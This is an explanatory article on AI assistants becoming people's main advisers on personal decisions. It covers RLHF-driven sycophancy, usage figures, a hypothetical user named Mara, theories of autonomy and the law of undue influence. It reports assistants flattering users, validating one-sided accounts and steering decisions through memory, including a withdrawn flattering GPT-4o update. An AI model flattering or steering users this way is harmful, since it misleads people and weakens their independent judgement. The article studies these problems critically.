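# AI assistants and undue influence over personal decisions

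## How an AI assistant becomes a person's main adviser

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it is given. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to draft letters, write software and look things up. They also ask them whether to leave a partner, what to do with their savings and whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. For some users, the assistant has become the main adviser, the source they consult first and most often about personal decisions.

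Advice is supposed to influence people, so influence alone is not a problem. Lawyers and philosophers worry about undue influence, which is influence so strong that a decision no longer counts as the free act of the person who made it. It usually arises in a relationship of trust, and they developed the idea to deal with influence by priests, solicitors, carers and relatives. Whether it fits an AI assistant depends partly on how companies build and tune these systems.

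### How companies train and personalise assistants

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Companies turn it into an assistant in a second stage, which relies in large part on human ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores any answer. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater would be to pick the higher-scoring answer. The company then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The score reflects what raters liked, which is close to good advice on many questions but not on others.

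Raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's existing beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the main evidence, from Sharma and colleagues in 2024, who found this preference in a set of ratings that Anthropic used. Training on such ratings encourages sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support.

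Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. In the simplest case, every answer that endorses the user's view scores d points higher than every answer that challenges it. Training with strength β then multiplies the odds of an endorsing answer by e^(βd). If the original model endorsed the user's view 40% of the time and βd equals 1, the rate after training is about 64%. When scores vary within each group, as they do in practice, light training increases agreement whenever endorsing answers score higher on average. Heavy training can increase agreement if just a few flattering answers have extremely high scores.

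By the same algebra, the effect nearly vanishes when the original model gives the same answer whatever the user believes, as it might with simple arithmetic. A question like "Should I leave him?" has no such settled answer, so the model's advice probably has more room to drift, even if nobody at the company intends it. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and many personal questions don't involve a belief that is plainly true or false, but their basic result holds for any measurable trait of an answer.

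AI companies do try to reduce sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which users sought guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship cases, with a separate copy of Claude grading the answers, and the rate in relationship guidance halved from one model version to the next. The company could not say how much of that drop came from the new training data.

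After training, the system prompt and personalisation also shape an assistant's answers. The system prompt is text that the company, or a business building on its model, places before the conversation to set the tone, role and limits. Users usually do not see it. Personalisation means adapting answers to stored or inferred information about the user, including memory of earlier conversations. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, the version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI launched in June 2026 draws inferences about the user, revises them over time, and has a summary page where the user can correct the result. Users who want to check it therefore need to review what the system inferred as well as what they told it. In OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts about users rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026.

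Personalisation also affects tone. OpenAI's Fidji Simo argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that ChatGPT should be more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct in search. OpenAI made its default model more personal in May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that the change could lead people to rely on it more.

### How much personal advice people ask for

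On 29 November 2026, The New York Times reported that, according to an internal OpenAI document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations involved life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) and Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) repeat both figures. Faisal adds that an employee passed the document to the newspaper and that OpenAI has not published the 15% figure, but does not define "life advice".

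Anthropic's published definition covers conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives, and excludes requests for facts or general opinions. Anthropic filtered a million conversations for unique users, which left roughly 639,000, and found that 37,657 of these, about 6%, met the definition. People often misquote this as 6% of the full million. Faisal attributes the figure to a different Anthropic study, of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, on how far conversations could distort users' judgment. Of the conversations that met the definition, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

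The two companies' figures differ tenfold, which looks odd. Interpersonal problems would account for around 7% of ChatGPT conversations, while relationships account for 0.7% of Claude's. Other counts widen the range. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote a 2025 study of ChatGPT use with OpenAI researchers, listed several in his newsletter forklightning. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reported an earlier Anthropic figure, and Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) examined the usage files that OpenAI released in October 2026.

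| Share | What it covers | Unit | Service and date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | Asking for information or advice of any kind | Messages | ChatGPT, July 2025 | forklightning |
| 28.1% | Practical guidance: how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | Messages | ChatGPT, September 2026 | Rijo |
| 15% | "Life advice", undefined | Conversations | ChatGPT, reported November 2026 | Faisal |
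| 6% | What the user should do in their own life | Conversations, filtered for unique users | Claude, March–April 2026 | Anthropic |
| 2.9% | Emotional support, relationship advice, coaching, companionship | Conversations | Claude, 2025 | ForkLog |
| 1.9% | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | ChatGPT, 2025 | forklightning |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from whether a study counts conversations or messages. If someone sends forty messages about a break-up in one conversation and one about a recipe in another, 50% of their conversations are personal but 98% of their messages are. Deming's team classified single messages, using the ten before them as context, because many people keep one long conversation that jumps between subjects. Each message was assigned only one of 24 topics. A request for help wording a text to an ex was therefore probably classified as writing,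 and a question about savings as factual information or how-to advice, so the 1.9% probably understates how often people bring ChatGPT a personal decision. The 52% overstates it, because OpenAI's definition of "asking" includes seeking advice for better decisions at work, at school or in personal life, which is much broader than Anthropic's "what should I do?".

The samples differ too. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal accounts, which makes the share of personal use higher than it would be across all accounts. It also omits people who opted out of having their data used for training, who may well include those with the most private questions. The 15% and the 6% are best read as measures of different things in different groups of users, so they do not show that ChatGPT users seek advice two and a half times as often.

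Even the lowest figure, 1.9% of messages, comes to nearly 50 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection in 2025. This estimate is based on Deming's figure for tutoring and teaching, which made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day.

Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30. Neither result shows whether people turn to the chatbot first. In a Korean survey reported in 김's *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (2026), 1,110 Generation Z jobseekers named whom they turn to first with a worry: 31% chose friends, 26% generative AI, 18% family, 13% a partner and 4% a professional counsellor. Of those who had confided in AI, 76% said they had acted on its advice. Young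 jobseekers do not represent the wider population, and turning to AI first does not by itself make it a person's main adviser.

How people come to rely on an AI assistant as their main adviser is less well documented. In Deming's data, non-work messages grew eightfold in the year from June 2024, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. More than two thirds of the non-work growth came from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. Personal use made up a larger share of people's messages the longer they stayed. This is consistent with a gradual shift, in which someone first asks for help with a spreadsheet and months later asks about their marriage.

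### What separates an assistant from a human adviser

Human advice is limited because friends tire of a subject, therapists see people by appointment and financial advisers charge fees. Waiting for advice is inconvenient, but it gives people time to change their minds or talk to someone else. An AI assistant is available at any hour, and each further question costs almost nothing. A user can repeat the same question in different words and stop when the assistant gives the answer they want.

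Most people divide their affairs among several advisers. A therapist hears about the marriage, a financial adviser about the money, and a sister about both, though she forgets much of it. An assistant with memory can draw on all of this in every answer, which makes its advice more relevant but also allows a mistaken inference about one area to affect its advice about another.

However, an assistant relies mostly on the user's own account. A friend has often met the user's partner, and a couples therapist hears from both people. Therapists who see one person alone have the same handicap, but their training prepares them for it. Anthropic found cases where Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's version. Assistants also readily answer questions that nobody could answer. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own model behaviour team warned of ChatGPT jumping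 into analysis without enough context and giving definite replies to questions such as "Will he love me again?"

AI assistants also differ from human advisers in accountability. A financial adviser in Britain needs a regulator's authorisation and must recommend what suits the client, and a therapist usually answers to a professional body. A general-purpose assistant has no such professional duties by default. Friends have none either, but they have to face the person they advised afterwards. An assistant's supplier also advises millions of people at once. A therapist who starts flattering clients harms a few dozen people, whereas OpenAI's flattering update in 2025 reached users everywhere.

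Some of the features that make an assistant a person's main adviser also bring real benefits. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a February 2025 survey of 499 US adults with ongoing mental health conditions who had used language models. Nearly half used chatbots for mental health support, with 90% giving accessibility as a leading reason and 70% affordability. Anthropic also found users telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or pay for a professional. Without an assistant, these people would often have no adviser at all, so a good therapist is the wrong comparison.

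Users also tend to like the advice they get. More than half of the UK adults who had sought personal or relationship advice from AI found it more helpful than friends or family, according to polling by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026). Anthropic found in its study of emotional conversations that users' expressed mood typically improved as they talked. Faisal retells the Times's account of a couple in their forties who use ChatGPT as a mediator because it slows their arguments down. None of this shows whether the decisions were better. Satisfaction is weak evidence of that when the product has been tuned on what people like to hear, and mood measured during a conversation does not show how the person was doing the following month. Still, feeling calmer and less alone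 with a problem has some value in itself.

### The case of Mara

In a hypothetical case, Mara, who lives with her partner, asks an assistant to help her word a message to him after a quarrel. The message is tactful and works well. Over the next two weeks, she describes other quarrels and asks whether his behaviour is normal. By the fourth week, she is asking whether to leave him.

In the sixth week she asks where to put £40,000 of savings. She has only asked about separation, but the assistant's memory now says she is planning one, so it recommends keeping the money easily accessible for a deposit and rent. She finds this thoughtful. In the eighth week she asks what kind of person stays so long in a relationship like hers. The assistant warmly and fluently describes someone who puts other people's needs first, and she starts to use the phrase about herself. She used to ring her sister about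 such things, but now she tells her afterwards.

By the end of the tenth week, Mara has decided to leave the relationship, has a plan for the money and sees her own character differently. None of the assistant's answers contained an obvious falsehood. Nobody threatened her, and she asked every question herself. She says she has not thought so clearly in years, and she may be right. The relationship may be bad, and a wise friend with ten weeks to talk it through might have led her to the same conclusions. The assistant's influence on her was certainly strong, which leaves the question of what would make it undue.

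## What makes a decision a person's own

Decisional autonomy means making decisions from beliefs, values and reasoning that are one's own. It is part of personal autonomy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from moral autonomy, the Kantian idea of a capacity to give oneself the moral law. "One's own" is difficult to define. Mara got most of her values from her parents, school and sister long before she asked an assistant anything, and few people would say that this makes her decisions someone else's. Theories of autonomy try to separate ordinary influences like these from influences that make a decision no longer a person's own.

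### The main accounts

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people can reflect on their desires and want only some of them to lead to action. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have such a desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire lead to action. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act lacks the will he wants. On this account, Mara's decision is her own if she wants to leave and, on reflection, also wants that desire to guide her, regardless of how those desires arose. Ten weeks in, she apparently meets both conditions.

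Critics object to Frankfurt's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a hypnotist who implants a desire along with everything else the account requires. On this account, the victim would count as autonomous while carrying out the hypnotist's plan.

Gerald Dworkin argues in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided the process of identifying meets certain constraints. He calls this requirement "procedural independence" (quoted in Vice, *Personal Autonomy*, 1999), meaning that nothing may influence the process in a way that makes it alien to the person. Hypnosis plainly violates this requirement. It is harder to decide whether ten weeks of warm agreement from an AI assistant does, because a good friend's encouragement can also change what someone approves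 of in herself.

John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. Under his 1991 test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Christman later replaced resistance with alienation, so that a desire fails the test if reflecting on its origins would lead her to judge it negatively or feel estranged from it. Mara could try this, since the assistant keeps a transcript and her sister does not. She might reread the ten weeks of conversation, notice that the assistant heard only her side, and feel no different about leaving, or she might feel that it had led her along. The test works less well when an influence has altered the standards she would judge it by, an objection Paul Benson raised about people who grow up with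 oppressive norms.

Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) requires an adequate range of options and independence from other people's will, as well as the necessary mental abilities. A man stuck in a pit with enough food can choose when to eat and sleep, but he has no real say in how his life goes. Mara has £40,000 and could rent a flat, so she has options, and the assistant arguably made them clearer to her. Nobody coerced her, but Raz holds that manipulation also violates independence, so his verdict would depend on whether the assistant's influence amounted to manipulation.

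Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a 2000 collection, give social relationships a larger role. On some of them, relationships help or hinder the development of autonomy. On others, including Marina Oshana's, a person's social position is part of what autonomy is. Oshana requires "de facto power and authority" over the choices that shape one's life, so a woman without it lacks autonomy even if she is content. For Mara, this means asking who holds the tenancy, whether her partner controls the money and whether she still has people to turn to. An assistant that helped her out of a controlling relationship would probably increase her autonomy, even if she followed its plan rather passively, but it would count against her autonomy if the assistant became the only one she talked to.

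Khader (2020) points out that some theorists treat a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission as autonomous, while others reject any theory that allows this. Theorists therefore have no agreed test to apply to Mara. Applying Christman's account would require her transcript, and applying Oshana's would also require her tenancy agreement.

### Deciding alone, deciding well and keeping every skill

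Most of these theorists agree that autonomy does not require people to decide by themselves. Parents, teachers and friends make people capable of autonomy. People can also take expert advice and remain autonomous. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, imagines a patient whose doctor recommends medicine X. The patient then reads an open email on her screen and learns that she has a vendetta against him, wants X to harm him and thinks Y is best for his condition. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y. He is deferring to her judgement about his medical interests, so what she wants is irrelevant. He has set the goal of getting well, and she supplies knowledge about how to reach it.

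Autonomy also differs from deciding well. Mara might leave a kind man for poor reasons and still have made the decision herself, or an assistant might push her into a decision that turns out to be excellent but isn't her own. Some philosophers dispute this separation. Susan Wolf, for example, holds that autonomy requires an ability to recognise what is really right. However, if autonomy meant choosing correctly, a company could easily justify paternalistic product design by claiming to override its users' choices for the sake of their autonomy.

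A person also doesn't need to keep every skill. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. A sailor with GPS still chooses the port, and the researchers don't consider this loss disempowering. They reserve that term for inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically the person's, and actions that conflict with the person's values. In their view, losing a skill matters when the person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. If Mara could no longer tell whether an evening with her partner had been a good one until she had described it to the assistant, she would have lost something she needs in order to choose.

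### The argument against habitual deference

The case for worrying about someone like Mara can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Questions such as whether to leave a partner turn on the person's own values.
2. A verdict from outside need not track those values.
3. Adopting such a verdict unexamined makes the decision less the person's own.

If all three hold, habitual deference on value-laden questions reduces autonomy.

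The premise about values is only partly true of most real questions. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) distinguishes several kinds of deference. Someone may rely on another person for facts, such as whether an animal can suffer. They may ask a priest to weigh values they already hold, such as honesty against honouring their parents. Or they may adopt a value they did not have before. Howell finds each kind more troubling than the last. "Should I leave him?" can involve all of them. The answer depends partly on whether couples who quarrel like this tend to recover, which is a factual question, and partly on how much weight to give security against being listened to. If her partner were violent, almost any set of values would favour getting to safety, and relying on outside advice would do little to reduce her autonomy.

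Any adviser's verdict can fail to match Mara's values, so the more important question is how often it does. An assistant with ten weeks of her messages might sometimes judge her values better than her sister would. But Mara wrote many of those messages after quarrels, and training can push an assistant towards whatever view the user already seems to hold, which may be a poor guide to what she values in calmer moments. The savings advice in week six served a separation she had asked about but not yet chosen. Some decisions also change the person who makes them, so there may be no settled values for the advice to match.

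The third premise depends largely on the word "unexamined". Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, so if Mara asks for advice and comes to believe the conclusion because of the reasons given, she is no longer deferring. This can be hard to tell. Garnett describes people who hide their deference, even from themselves, by citing good reasons that do not move them, sometimes reasons that the other party supplied. Assistants usually supply reasons with their verdicts, so Mara will nearly always have some to give, whether or not they moved her. A better check is whether she would have found the opposite verdict just as convincing with equally fluent reasons.

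Howell doubts that even genuine deference takes away a person's autonomy. She can freely choose to defer, and she remains free to act or not act on what she is told. She depends on something outside herself, but everyone does, and if that were enough to destroy autonomy, nobody would have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the related point that a person who follows advice still acts on her own judgement that she should follow it.

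### The willing deferrer

Suppose that six months later Mara thinks carefully about her past decisions. She made the worst ones late at night and under pressure, and the assistant's suggestions have mostly turned out well. She concludes that the assistant should decide for her from now on, and she is glad to be someone who lives this way.

On Frankfurt's account, Mara's decisions are her own, since she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the assistant's verdicts. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously choose to live at others' command, so he would ask only whether she came to endorse the arrangement independently. Christman would ask how her endorsement developed. If the assistant spent those months telling her how wise she was to consult it, the endorsement is suspect on both accounts. Oshana would ask whether Mara still has the power to take her decisions back. Andrea Westlund's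 test, as Lee (2022) describes it, is whether a person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism. If Mara's sister challenges the arrangement, Mara passes by engaging with the objections, but she probably fails if she can only report what the assistant thinks of them.

Philosophers have argued for decades about Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his job and is proud to serve him. Garnett calls her "autonomously nonautonomous". Similarly, a woman who has always wanted to be a soldier may freely enlist and then have to obey orders. She has second-order autonomy, because she chose that life, but little first-order autonomy within it. Garnett also describes a man who gives up his dream of architecture and takes over the family farm because his father wants him to. Although he chose to obey, his career was his father's choice.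 Garnett compares such a life to a novel whose writer has taken the plot from someone else, and concludes that a fully self-authored life needs both kinds of autonomy.

This can't simply be applied to an assistant. Garnett argues that the Deferential Wife is under her husband's rule because she treats his wishes as reasons in themselves, whatever they are. Mara instead trusts the assistant's judgement, as the patient trusts the doctor's, and Garnett deliberately leaves open when that kind of trust threatens autonomy. A few users seem closer to the wife. Sharma and colleagues found people who addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. For other users, the comparison with the novel still has some force, because a borrowed plot isn't the writer's own, whether or not its source wanted anything from the writer.

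So a weaker form of the third premise holds. When Mara defers willingly, each particular decision becomes less her own, but the choice to live this way can still be hers, and other people should generally respect it. In month six, she endorsed the arrangement based on her own assessment of the assistant's record. But if by year three she can assess that record only by asking the assistant, her continued approval is much weaker evidence that the arrangement is still her own.

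### The debate on moral deference

A related debate concerns moral questions, such as whether Mara was wrong to read her partner's messages. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that reliably answers them. Most people happily follow Google Maps, but many feel there is something wrong with following Google Morals. Rice University's *‘A natural fit’* reports that Howell now regards the app as more than a thought experiment.

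Unease about deferring to others on moral questions is puzzling if those questions have true answers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of John, who comes to believe that eating meat is permissible purely because Stephanie tells him so. This seems suspicious in a way that trusting someone about geography does not. Yet if there are moral facts, as Sarah McGrath has argued, some people should be better placed to find them, and deferring to them should be unobjectionable.

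One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, since checking someone's record seems to require knowing the answers already. Howell replies that people face much the same difficulty with top scientists and defer to them anyway, and that relying on Google Morals would seem wrong even if everyone knew it was reliable. Alison Hills argues more convincingly that deference can provide knowledge without understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion in a similar case, which someone who has only looked up the answer often can't do.

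Howell thinks this is still incomplete. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google whether needless pain is bad and works everything out from there. Urkel can explain his conclusions very well, yet he seems less admirable than Ursula, who is bad at explaining herself but reliably feels and does the right thing. Howell thinks beliefs based on deference tend to be cut off from a person's character. You can learn from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera and still have no desire to hear it. Similarly, you can learn from someone else that an act was wrong without feeling anything about it or becoming less likely to repeat it.

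David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people ought to reduce their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to an available expert can be admirable and even obligatory. A person who insists on working everything out alone may be putting someone else's interests at risk. Enoch accepts that deference feels odd. He attributes this to the emotions connected with moral judgement, which should respond to the particular thing that was bad and not just to the fact that it was wrong. If Mara apologises because the assistant told her she was in the wrong, she may be sorry for having done something wrong without being sorry that she read what her partner wrote to his mother.

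Enoch's argument is strong when the adviser is more reliable, but an assistant that hears only one side of a quarrel often won't be. The argument also applies more naturally to whether Mara owes an apology than to whether she should leave, since leaving and staying might both be morally permissible. Howell and Hills locate the problem in character and understanding. If they are right, some worries about AI advice have little to do with autonomy and would remain even if the user freely chose to defer.

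### An assistant that is always right about Mara

Now suppose an assistant could always predict what Mara would choose after a year of reflection, with all the relevant facts and no pressure from anyone. She asks whether to leave, it answers that she would choose to, and she packs. We have stipulated that its answers track her values, so the second premise is false. If her decision still isn't fully her own, the reason can't be that the assistant was inaccurate.

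On Frankfurt's account, Mara's decision lacks very little of what would make it her own, because she wants to do what she would choose on reflection and is happy to be moved by that desire. For Dworkin, the answer depends on whether she must actually reflect critically, which she has not done. Theorists disagree about whether such conditions must actually hold or whether it is enough that they would hold in suitable circumstances. Christman's test is hypothetical, but it concerns how she came to have the desire. A prediction that she would choose to leave does not settle whether she would feel alienated on learning that she had left because of a prediction. Some people would be grateful to have saved a year, and others would feel that they had not made the decision themselves.

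Raz would find that Mara still has her options and that nobody is bending her will. But he also thought of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, and it is difficult to say that Mara authored this decision. Garnett's concern about rule by others mostly does not apply, since Mara is following only a judgement she would have made herself. On Oshana's account, Mara would have less power over her life than she seems to if the company behind the predictor could change the answers without her noticing, even if it never did. Mara would also have trouble with Westlund's test, because when her partner asks why she is leaving, she can say only that she would have decided to.

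Howell comes closest to this case when he considers people who defer to themselves. A man with amnesia who discovers he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should adopt that belief. But if he discovers he used to believe abortion was wrong, adopting that belief on this basis alone seems problematic. The belief may be correct, but he would hold it without the feelings and reasons that would connect it to the rest of his outlook. Howell extends the point to judgements a person will make in future. Mara would likewise have the conclusion of a year's thinking without having grieved, become sure or learned what she could not live with, so she would need to ask again in her next relationship.

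The predictor may not be possible for the questions people would most want it to answer. A year of reflection could change what Mara cares about, and the result might depend on whom she talked to and which memories came up first. If different years of honest reflection would lead her to different choices, there is no single answer to predict, and the assistant would be choosing one for her. Where there is a stable answer, a more accurate assistant would be less likely to steer her against her values, but it would also give her less reason to work out the answer herself.

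## Undue influence in law, and whether a machine can exert it

For more than two centuries, English judges have had to decide when a person may take back a gift or escape a contract because of someone else's influence, though they too have no agreed theory of autonomy. They use the doctrine of undue influence, which belongs to equity, a body of law that the old Court of Chancery developed to supplement the common law. In 1807 Lord Eldon heard the case of a widow who had settled property on a clergyman while he was managing her affairs. She had plainly meant to do it, so Eldon asked "how the intention was produced". Christman's account of autonomy starts from a similar question about how a desire developed.

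The leading modern decision is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard eight appeals together. In each case a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, said that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

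### What a claimant has to prove

Actual undue influence is overt improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The claimant has to prove that the pressure occurred and led to the transaction, but she does not have to show that she got a bad deal.

Presumed undue influence covers relationships in which one person trusts or depends on another so much that no pressure is necessary. A claim usually runs like this:

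1. The claimant shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had gained ascendancy over her.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.
3. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted freely.
4. If that evidence is missing or too weak, the court infers that undue influence brought the transaction about.

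Courts presume that one person had influence over the other in some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, and no evidence can displace that presumption. They do not presume it between husband and wife. Even where courts presume influence, the transaction must also call for explanation. Lord Nicholls pointed out that otherwise a court would have to treat a child's Christmas present to a parent as suspicious. A transaction needs a stronger explanation the more it disadvantages the vulnerable person.

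Defendants usually answer the inference by showing that the claimant had independent advice. This often works, but people can understand exactly what they are doing and still act under someone's influence, so whether advice freed the claimant from that influence is a question of fact in each case. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords said that when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank should get written confirmation from a solicitor that he has explained the documents and the risks to her. *Box ticking justice* (2025) describes this protection as an illusion in practice. An AI assistant that ends its answer by suggesting the user consult a professional provides even weaker protection, because nobody checks whether she does.

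The influence need not be the only cause of the transaction. According to a case note, *Undue Influence* (2002), the Court of Appeal held soon after *Etridge* that claimants do not have to prove they would have refused without the influence. A claimant who wins has the transaction undone, which normally means each side returns what it received. She can lose this right by waiting too long after the influence has ended, or by confirming the transaction once she is free of it.

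Lord Clyde doubted whether dividing undue influence into "actual" and "presumed" was useful. He found the contrast illogical because "actual" describes what happened and "presumed" describes how someone proves it. The division still shows that a claimant can win without pointing to a threat, lie or heated conversation. That matters for Mara, whose ten weeks with the assistant contained none of these.

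### Three trusted advisers

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman in her thirties joined an Anglican sisterhood after her spiritual adviser introduced her to it. She took vows of poverty and obedience and gave the sisterhood nearly everything she owned. Its rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal found that nobody had pressed her beyond what the vows and rules involved, and that the superior had kept nothing for herself. It still held that the gifts had been open to challenge, because the woman had made them under strong religious influence and without independent advice. But she had left in 1879 and waited about six years to sue, so she recovered nothing.

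*Tate v Williamson* (1866) concerned an Oxford undergraduate who was in debt and estranged from his family. A relative sent Williamson to advise him on his debts. Williamson offered to buy the young man's estate and obtained a valuation that included the minerals under it. Without disclosing the valuation, he bought the estate for about half its value. The young man soon drank himself to death, and the court later set the sale aside. Williamson did not need to dominate his client, because the client trusted him and did not know about the valuation, which would have changed his mind.

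In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), the Court of Appeal set aside a guarantee that Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer, had given for his son's failing company. Bundy and the company banked at the same branch. An assistant manager came with the son to Bundy's farmhouse, his only real asset, and brought completed forms. Bundy signed a guarantee secured on the house for more than it was worth. The manager accepted in court that Bundy had relied on him for advice. Banks do not normally have to tell customers to get independent advice, but two of the judges held that this bank should have done so because it had become Bundy's trusted adviser. Lord Denning proposed a general principle about unequal bargaining power, which the House of Lords later rejected.

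*Bundy* is probably the most useful of the three for AI assistants because the judges looked at how the bank and its customer had actually dealt with each other. A court that took the same approach might give less weight to terms of service saying that an assistant does not give professional advice. The comparison with *Allcard* is weaker because no rule stops Mara from ringing her sister, though she does so less often and later. A court could still take into account that she made a large decision without talking to anyone else.

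### California's four factors

Section 15610.70 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes them to act or refrain from acting, and "results in inequity". Courts must consider four factors, which the table applies to Mara's ten weeks.

| Factor | Evidence the statute mentions | Mara and the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
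| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, age, emotional distress, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | Distress after quarrels and less contact with her sister, with a written record of both |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Position as a fiduciary, relative, carer, spiritual adviser or expert | Fluent, confident answers on money and character, without any professional status |
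| Tactics | Control over medication, sleep, information or contact with others; affection or intimidation; haste or secrecy | Warmth, but no haste, secrecy or control over her daily life |
| Fairness of the result | Economic consequences, departure from earlier intentions, value given for value received | Savings kept accessible at little cost; a break-up that is hard to value |

Mara's case looks fairly strong on the first factor, arguable on the second and weak on the other two. Under the statute, an unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. She would probably lose, and she may not be able to use the section at all, because it is part of a law that protects people aged 65 or over and dependent adults.

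The factors are still useful as a checklist. An adviser needs only apparent authority, so the assistant's lack of qualifications would not rule out undue influence. The words "should have known" also matter for a system with memory, which may hold weeks of messages about a user's distress even if no employee has read them. Boyle (2024), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, argues that courts should drop vulnerability from the traditional test because it leaves too much to a judge's subjective view. Without it, the test would work much less well for AI assistants, because whether a warm answer has no effect or settles a decision often depends on the user's situation.

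### Wrongdoing or impaired consent

Lawyers disagree about why courts undo these transactions. Rick Bigwood, a contract scholar, argued in the 1990s and afterwards that courts do so because the stronger party has wrongly exploited the weaker one. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in 1995 that the reason is that the weaker party's consent was impaired. On their account, she depended so heavily on the other person that she could not make an independent judgement, and the other person may have done nothing wrong.

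Both sides can cite judges in support. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls said that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused influence. In a 2003 Privy Council case, Lord Millett said that equity does not intervene unless someone has abused their influence, however great it is. In *Allcard*, Lindley LJ held that the doctrine rests on saving people from being victimised, not from their own folly.

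But Cotton LJ said in the same case that when courts presume influence from a relationship, they act on grounds of public policy and do not need a wrongful act. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), a sick man who lived alone gave almost £300,000, over 90% of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who had been caring for him. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside and said that even "unimpeachable" conduct on her part would be no defence. Two years later Mummery LJ repeated that the basis for intervening is not a dishonest or wrongful act by the recipient. Australia's High Court is closer still to Birks and Chin. In 1983 Deane J said that undue influence "looks to the quality of the consent or assent of the weaker party".

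The view that impaired consent is enough depends on what the claimant is asking for. If someone pays the same bill twice by mistake, the recipient has to return the second payment, although he did nothing wrong and may not have noticed. The payer does not have to show fault because she is asking for her money back, not compensation for an injury. Birks and Chin treat undue influence similarly. For them, the defect lies in how the claimant came to part with her property. The influencer's intentions may help to prove that defect, but they are not part of it. In principle, then, an influencer with no intentions could produce it.

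The main difficulty with the impaired consent view is that it can be unfair to the other party, who has usually given something in return and made plans around the contract. It seems harsh to undo the deal because of a state of mind he neither caused nor knew about. Nearly everyone who trusts an adviser also thinks less independently as a result, so judges need some way to tell when dependence has become excessive, and they can do this by looking for exploitation. Supporters of impaired consent can reply that the transaction must also call for explanation, which already protects most ordinary deals.

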